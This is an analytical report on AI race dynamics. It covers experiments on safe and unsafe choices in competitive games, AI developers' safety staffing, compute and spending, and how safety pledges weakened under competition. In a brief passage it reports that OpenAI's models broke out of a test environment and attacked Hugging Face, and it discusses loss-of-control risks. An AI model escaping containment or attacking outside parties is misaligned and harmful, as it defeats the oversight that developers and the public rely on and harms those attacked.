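At the two higher risks, two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can do better still by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, that single choice puts the player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. By Dafoe's definition, competitive pressure between level players is extreme in this game.

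### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. The second was that their appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked beforehand, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held, as both groups chose Unsafe at practically the same rate and people's choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

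People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and simple comparisons with the other two groups are statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved. It also had more South Africans, at 69 percent, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. The differences in Unsafe choices are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

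Raising the danger to participants from 60 to 90 percent did not make them more careful. Perhaps both numbers looked high, or one cheap Unsafe choice was attractive at either level. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that developers will slow down on their own when they think the danger has grown.

### What went with Unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict Unsafe choices, using 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards by 338 participants in 172 pairs. These analyses are exploratory: the researchers chose them after seeing the data, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction that came true. The table compares their main regressions with the mixed-effects model they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. A positive coefficient means Unsafe becomes more likely.

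| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Main regressions | Registered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.61 to 0.86, p = 0.002 or lower | 0.28, p = 0.057 |
| One more step of lead, if both last chose Safe | −0.30, p = 0.048, or −0.24, p = 0.113 | −0.29, p = 0.064 |
| Player chose Unsafe in round one | 0.21 to 0.29, significant in one of three versions | Not included |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | No clear effect | −0.62, p below 0.001 |

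The link between a rival's last choice and a player's next one is the best supported of the exploratory findings. With a coefficient of 0.61, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. In the registered model, the chance rises only to 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses significance. Part of the association may therefore reflect some pairs choosing Unsafe more often throughout. But because the pairing was random, a pair's high baseline could itself come from the two players provoking each other early on. If developers behave similarly, one company that skips its usual tests could lead others to do the same, so rivals' conduct is a candidate for monitoring under a safety rule.

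The study's title is based on its finding about race position, which is much less certain. When both players last chose Safe, each additional step of lead is associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This association is statistically significant only if the regression also includes the first-round choice. When the player's own last choice was Unsafe, the relationship reverses, and the summed coefficients give roughly a fifth higher odds for each additional step of lead.

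A likely reason is that Unsafe play itself puts people in front. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter would have to assign leads at random to separate the effect of position from the habits that produced it.

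The rules of the game could also explain why trailing players choose Unsafe, even if they do not fear falling behind. Losers face no setback, so a player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing unless they catch up. A trailing AI developer's model, however, can do damage whether or not the company wins.

First-round choices also predicted later ones, but less strongly once the regressions included what happened in between. Together, all these predictors left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

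### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population to see which of four strategies do well in such a race. Its members tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, while Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then does the same.

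At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Always Unsafe spreads. At 60 percent the aggressive copier does, and at 90 percent the cautious copier does. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can play Unsafe once, copy Safe from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. The cautious copier succeeds at 90 percent partly because of a quirk in the rules, which lets it collect its round earnings without ever facing the setback while it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival.

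When copying is strong, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. The rates in the experiment varied much less, at 64, 56 and 56 percent. To match the data, the researchers had to assume that players follow success only loosely and switch at random more often. The model explains why copying a rival can help a player, but because it was adjusted to match the data, its fit adds little evidence that people really choose this way.

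### Trailing in other tournaments

In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) had 60 Norwegian students compete in groups of three over nine rounds. Each round, a student received 100 units of play money and decided how much to stake on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Only the student with the most play money in each group won a prize, which was 600 kroner (about $108 at the time).

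Students who were behind staked 68 units on average, while leaders staked 47. Here too, habit could explain some of the gap, since students usually lose the lottery and heavy gamblers therefore tend to fall behind. But the gap remains when the researchers control for each student's stake in the previous round, so this is better evidence about the effect of trailing than the AI-race game provides. Another 60 students saw the standings only every three rounds and had to set their stakes for three rounds at a time. Among them, those who were behind staked clearly more than leaders only in the last three rounds.

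Risk-taking also depends on how far behind a competitor is. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for large rewards and found that risk-taking peaked just behind the leaders and was lower further down, as Dafoe's slope would suggest. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, showed that risk-taking in a two-person contest depends on both the size of the lead and the correlation between the risky outcomes. If two gambles succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by copying the trailing player's gamble. Developers that take similar shortcuts might be in that situation, and a lead would then do less to encourage caution.

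Not every study finds that competitors take more risks when they are behind. *Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* looked for this effect among professional teams in a natural experiment, using the rules of a real competition to provide the comparison, and did not find it.

### More rivals and more news about them

Fernández Domingos and Han kept competition constant, with two players and the same prize in every race, so their results cannot show whether stronger competition makes people less careful. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) varied the competition in *No guts, no glory*, using a tournament in which betting on a lottery could only lower a contestant's chance of winning the prize, so any bet was a mistake. Each of the 192 students began every round with 100 units.

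The average bet was 18 units with two contestants, 37 with four, and about 50 when the four also learned the winner's total after each round. In that last setting, about nine in ten students placed a bet in the first round. The race models also predict less caution with more rivals, but in those models taking risks makes a competitor faster. The students gained nothing from their risks, and the researchers suspect that they were following a rule of thumb that winning takes daring. Competition may therefore push people to take more risk than rational competitors would take in a race.

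The higher the last winner's total, the more the other students bet in the next round, but those who saw someone win without betting became more likely to bet nothing themselves. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) likewise found that the effect of competitive pay on risk-taking depends critically on what people know about their peers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick news of a rival's progress supports restraint, but the students had no agreement to enforce. Publishing developers' progress might therefore help if they have an agreement, but add to the competitive pressure if they don't.

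### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven AI language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but the rival's last choice, the best predictor of people's next choice, was a weak predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas the same difference in risk was only modestly associated with people's choices.

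One sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks could change a model's rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a test of whether it could follow the game, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better. Even so, simulated races between language models are a poor substitute for experiments with people, because the outcome depends heavily on which model plays and how the experimenter describes its role.

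### From players to companies

A player in these games decides alone, within minutes, for a few pounds or a modest prize. A developer's decision to cut testing passes through managers, safety staff, lawyers and perhaps a board, any of whom may slow or hasten it. Professional experience doesn't obviously remove the effect of rank. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. Rankings alone led underperforming professionals to take more risk, whereas students responded only when their pay depended on winning. People whose careers depend on their standing may be more sensitive to it than the usual laboratory volunteers.

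Role-play more closely resembles a boardroom or a cabinet. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI races, participants act as the leaders of companies and states. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that their confidence was not clearly related to their accuracy. The game also has no controlled comparison between more and less competitive races.

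The larger gap between the AI-race game and a real race is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, while the harms that justify safety investment would fall largely on outsiders. People might take more care when others would suffer, or less when they would not suffer themselves. Experimenters can make players' choices affect other people. In *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (2018), Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel had 965 finance professionals invest on behalf of others while competing in rankings.

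None of these experiments gave players a safety budget, or a floor, trigger or common rule to protect it. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. Their game would need only small changes to do this. Pairs could agree before the race on a binding minimum number of Safe rounds, and a setback could take money from a third participant who has no say in the race.

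## What AI companies have spent on safety, in staff, compute and money

Unlike the players in the AI-race experiments, AI developers have safety budgets to cut, but they publish very little about them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give headcounts.

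Even Z.ai's number is hard to interpret. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. Customers notice that kind of failure, so a large part of the team's work is probably not what Dafoe would count as safety.

### Headcount

In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, worked full-time on safety. These figures come from Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*.

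Companies varied widely around the average. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. That seems low, since Anthropic named four safety teams in its answer to the Future of Life Institute and said it had others. Olson may have used a narrow definition of safety work, but Mentat found no published account of how she counted.

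The 3.4 percent is also a share of all employees, including those in sales and customer support, so safety's share of research and development staff must be higher. If half of the 11,000 employees worked in research and development, that share would be 6.8 percent.

A single count can't show whether safety staffing rose or fell. Days after the column appeared, according to Mentat, OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If it did, safety staff would become a smaller share of the workforce unless OpenAI added almost 200 of them.

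### Published research

Publications are easier to track over time. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model read each title and estimated how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger then sorted the items into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve for each company.

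Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The blogger had expected Anthropic to be well ahead and concluded that its reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

Safety's share of a company's publications can fall even if the company does as much safety research as before. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's safety work may have held steady while teams behind products such as its coding tool began to publish more.

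The rise at OpenAI could mislead in the opposite way. A developer in a tight race has good reason to keep its capability research secret, and if it stops publishing that research, safety's share of its published work rises. OpenAI's 59 posts also average only about six a year, so reclassifying one would shift a typical year's share by around 17 percentage points.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because a paper listed in an index is much easier to publish than a post on a company's front page. The blogger knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. If so, a publication count would miss some of their work.

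### Compute

Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published these estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI systems perform, and how well people oversee those systems.

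Anthropic's 6 percent is the best single figure available for any developer's safety share, and it is lower than the roughly 9 percent in Gan's baseline. If Anthropic divided its chips between research and customers as Gan's developers do, that 6 percent would be about 3.3 percent of all its compute.

The figure covers one week, which may not be typical. If Anthropic had been training a large new model that week and had used 50 percent more research compute, with the same amount going to safety, the share would have been 4 percent. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these.

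Anthropic also wrote that it expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. It did not say by how much, or which would change most. Still, the company is acknowledging that how it runs its research depends partly on what its rivals do.

### Time for testing

Companies rarely report testing time, which the race models suggest developers would cut first. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

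Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in a day what once took a team weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But one of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of automated tests will find problems that testers already knew to look for but may well miss others.

The date when a company gives many of its own teams access to a model also matters, as well as the release date. If the model can write code and act on the company's systems, testing that ends before public release may still come too late for some risks. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests were complete before this internal access. One company said they were, and another said they were complete only afterwards.

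Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. It did not mention the changes in the summary it published with the model, though it says its full reports on new flagship models are more detailed. Such changes may be harmless, but they make the length of the testing period a less reliable guide to how well a company tested the model it released.

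### Closures, mergers and departures

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its compute, after both of the team's leaders left. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum, the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

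The closest thing to a before-and-after headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained in August 2024. He said his concerns about the company's culture predated November 2023, when the board fired and soon rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He believed that people whose main concern was safety were "increasingly marginalized" after that.

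Kokotajlo had left the company and was counting only people who worked on AGI. OpenAI could have hired others for different safety work, or given the same work to people with other titles. People who leave a company may also stay in the field, as John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, did when he went to Anthropic. Departures can also reflect disagreements over things other than money. Memorandum reports that Brundage cited limits on what he could publish, and that William Saunders, a safety researcher, left amid concern that OpenAI was putting products first.

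OpenAI's changes in summer 2026 are harder to classify. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put its safety and research teams under a single leader in July, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

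A few weeks later, OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

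Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a team still exists when its work is divided in this way.

On this evidence, OpenAI moved safety staff in 2026 but did not cut them. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier and have more influence over its design. But they may also be easier to reassign before a launch, and no one outside the company would see that safety work had been cut. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. The timing was poor, because OpenAI made the change weeks after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

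Google moved a 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind. This would lower a count of DeepMind's safety staff by as many as 90, but might not change a count covering all of Google. The effect on safety investment depends on whether those people kept the same work, the same access to unreleased models and the same ability to delay a launch.

### What the accounts leave out

Company accounts should be the best source on how much money companies spend on safety. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty does not set an amount to spend on safety.

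*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter but gives no figure for safety. Accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to making models safer and how much to making them more capable.

Safety spending can be hard to separate from commercial spending, even for the company itself. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A document written to sell shares would tend to do that, so its tone is weak evidence about the safety budget.

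OpenAI's accounts provide even less information about safety spending. The company has filed a draft prospectus confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its shares to begin trading in 2027. But its audited results for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These headline figures do not list safety spending separately.

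OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that in March 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation committed to spend at least $1 billion within a year. A core focus is what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The money may be very useful, but it also covers other causes, and it cannot replace safety staff inside the company who have access to unreleased models and a say over their release.

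Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic publish a second document on the risks its products pose to everyone else. It would cover who checks the AI and whether they have enough time, records and authority to overrule it. He complains that the company's existing disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is meant to address such criticism by setting goals and providing evidence of progress each year. The first goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. A yearly figure for safety effort would still be a good start for judging whether competition is reducing it.

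### What a downturn would squeeze

The accounts are more useful for showing how a funding downturn would affect safety work. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than compute under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss itself does not indicate financial distress.

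Anthropic's larger exposure is the $895.4 billion it has contracted to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) breaks down that total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further amount outside it.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue over a year at the third-quarter rate | 67.8 |
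| Payments due in the year after September 30, 2026 | 69.8 |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | 146.6 |
| Total commitments | 895.4 |
| Part of the total that Anthropic may be able to end, or that depends on conditions | 213.8 |
| Estimated compute payments outside the total | 150 to 175 |

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the payments due in the first year would use up all of it. Anthropic could pay its staff and other bills from its reserves for some time. But nearly half of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or more than $110 billion each year after the first. Anthropic's plans therefore depend on continued rapid growth, new investment or getting out of some of its contracts.

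A company in that position could stop renting short-term compute, which would save up to $5 billion a quarter at the recent rate. It could also stop hiring, lay people off and end contracts with outside testers, and those cuts would directly affect safety work.

If a developer loses customers, its safety compute might shrink less than its safety staff. It may have chips that it has already agreed to pay for and cannot resell, and safety researchers could use them at little extra cost. A reserve fund for safety work during a slump would then do more good by paying salaries and outside testers than by buying compute. In a milder downturn, where customers still want every available chip, safety researchers would have to compete for compute as well.

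Anthropic is setting up a fund, but it would not serve as a reserve for the company's safety spending. Subject to shareholders' approval, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will receive 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund can therefore grow in good times, as a reserve should. But Anthropic intends it for purposes such as donations to nonprofits, while the company's own safety research stays on the operating budget. And because the fund holds Anthropic shares, it would lose value when the company was in trouble.

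### Whether a cycle is visible

The table sets the available evidence beside moments of pressure on the companies.

| Date | Pressure | Evidence on safety investment | Earlier figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | Board crisis at OpenAI and its aftermath | About 16 people on AGI safety at OpenAI | About 30 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI hurries to release new models | Days to test some models | Six months for GPT-4 |
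| March 2026 | OpenAI drops side projects as Anthropic's coding tools take off | About 373 safety staff at four companies | None |
| July 2026 | The US government has forced Anthropic to suspend a new model the month before | 6% of Anthropic's research compute | None |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI prepares to sell shares | Preparedness work divided among teams, with no apparent job losses | No headcount |
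| July to September 2026 | Price cuts and costly compute at Anthropic | None | None |

Only the first two rows compare safety investment over time, and it fell in both. Both rows are about OpenAI and rely on what former staff or unnamed people told reporters. The fall in testing time fits the prediction that a race reduces time first. The fall in staff fits less well, because people chose to leave after a fight over control of the company.

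Neither case shows a cycle, which would also require safety investment to recover once the pressure eased. Competition among these developers has mostly intensified since 2023, so there has been no calm period in which to look for a recovery. Anthropic and OpenAI have not had a funding slump in that time either. A decline caused by competition would look the same as one with a more lasting cause, such as the automation of testing.

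The share of publications about safety fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, although the two were competing with each other. This also doesn't fit the idea that competition reduces safety work at every company. The companies may have faced different levels of pressure, or they may have made different choices about what to publish.

The total amount of safety work has probably grown, at least at Anthropic. Its quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and its compute must have grown a great deal too. If its research compute grew fivefold in a year, safety's share would have had to fall from 30 percent to 6 percent for safety compute to stay the same. A fall that steep is possible but unlikely. The evidence is equally consistent with a smaller fall, say from 10 percent to 6, and with no fall.

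Anthropic's compute measure could resolve much of this if the company repeated it every quarter, kept the same definition of safety work, and reported total compute alongside the share. Its rivals would need to do the same. Measurements would be most informative in the weeks just before a major release, so an outside evaluator should choose the dates.

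## Company safety commitments and what happened to them under pressure

AI companies often promise to take safety seriously but seldom commit a specific amount of resources to it. OpenAI did in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

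### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of its computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team drew its chips from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, senior staff routinely refused. Tech Brew cites a *New Yorker* report that the team got only around 1 to 2%.

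OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, the reported 1 to 2 percent was on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so it could now meet the commitment only by counting compute it gives to other safety work.

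Even on the most generous reading, the pledge would soon have mattered little. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it set a minimum amount of safety compute rather than a minimum share of the total. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the pledged amount would have been 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two.

Competition was only part of the pressure on the pledge. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after the board crisis of November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", which sounds more like competitive pressure. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI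 did not respond to him, but Leike complained about compute under his own name. In all these accounts, nobody outside the normal budget process could make OpenAI provide the compute it had pledged.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers also make promises about what they will do when their models become dangerous. They make them in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023. Until February 2026, the framework committed the company not to train or release any model past a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

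Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic still promises a delay only for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and only in some circumstances. The first three rows of the table are listed by Anthropic, and the fourth covers the remaining cases.

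| Circumstances | What Anthropic promises | Promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' protection | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
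| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider pausing" | No |

Anthropic may therefore continue when it is in doubt, and it expects often to lack the information to know which case applies. It would still be bound in a close race among careful developers, somewhat like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, but that case looks unlikely. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C- for its plans against existential risk, so Anthropic could hardly claim strong evidence that its rivals had contained the danger.

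Anthropic's stated reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

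Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen". The company dropped the promise because it expected pressure, before any rival's recklessness had tested it. However, its models were getting close to the old trigger. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own aims. Outsiders cannot tell whether that influenced the rewrite.

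*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an insider's personal view, defends the change by noting that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

Anthropic had changed smaller commitments before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. In the same revision, it dropped a specific figure, 1 percent of compute, for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Both changes may have been sensible, but they removed numbers outsiders could have checked.

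In return for the lost trigger, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. Outsiders can criticise the reports. For example, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with changes discussed during the review. Such scrutiny can embarrass a company into doing more but can't force it to stop.

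### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

The framework also contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

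The last condition prevents two developers from undercutting each other in turn, since each would have to keep stronger protections than the other, but the least careful developer can still lead everyone else to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies each apply 10 units of protection and a fourth releases a comparable model with 2. All three may then drop to 3. The total falls from 32 units to 11 without any further change by the fourth company, and each of the others can truthfully say that its own change added little to an existing danger.

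OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised promise both weaken as competitive pressure rises. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when it loses its lead, which is when a month's delay hurts it most. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safeguards rather than on how close the rival is, but rivals are most likely to skip safeguards when they are hurrying to catch up or stay ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, the other player's last unsafe choice was the best-supported predictor of a player's next one. A competitor clause formally permits a company to respond to rivals in the same way.

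### When a rival's carelessness is a good reason to relax

A competitor clause is easier to justify for some dangers than for others. Criminals who want to misuse a model can choose whichever one has the weakest protection. Once a careless company has released a model that helps with a cyberattack, strict refusals by other companies inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. OpenAI's clause makes reasonable sense for this kind of misuse.

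Loss of control is different, because each developer's models are a separate source of danger. It is no less useful for OpenAI to contain its agents when a rival fails to contain its own. Yet OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks. Limiting the clause to misuse of models already available to the public would make it much less dangerous while preserving most of its justification.

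The models give some support to Anthropic's argument about delay. In Gan's model, a developer that holds back alone achieves less than a third of what the same restraint by all developers would. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. Each may sincerely believe that it is more careful than the company that would take its place, but they can't all be right. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further, telling Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

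Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, provided that several leading developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. This is a request for a common rule, but until one exists, it also excuses Anthropic from pausing alone.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, and some now made their restraint depend on competitors. The Institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and said it was unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without the agreement of top executives. Semafor reports that Demis Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

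The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's reviewers share that concern. Their views matter more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, because anyone can check that finding against the published texts. Anthropic's explanation of its rewrite also confirms the finding in its own case. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. It argued that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Its reply did not address promises to pause, which were an issue for the larger developers.

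The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Within three months, two of the four companies had paused some of their training.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own Critical threshold. OpenAI later described what it did next in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack.

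| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Judged that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
| August 18 | Announced the pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run under new security rules |
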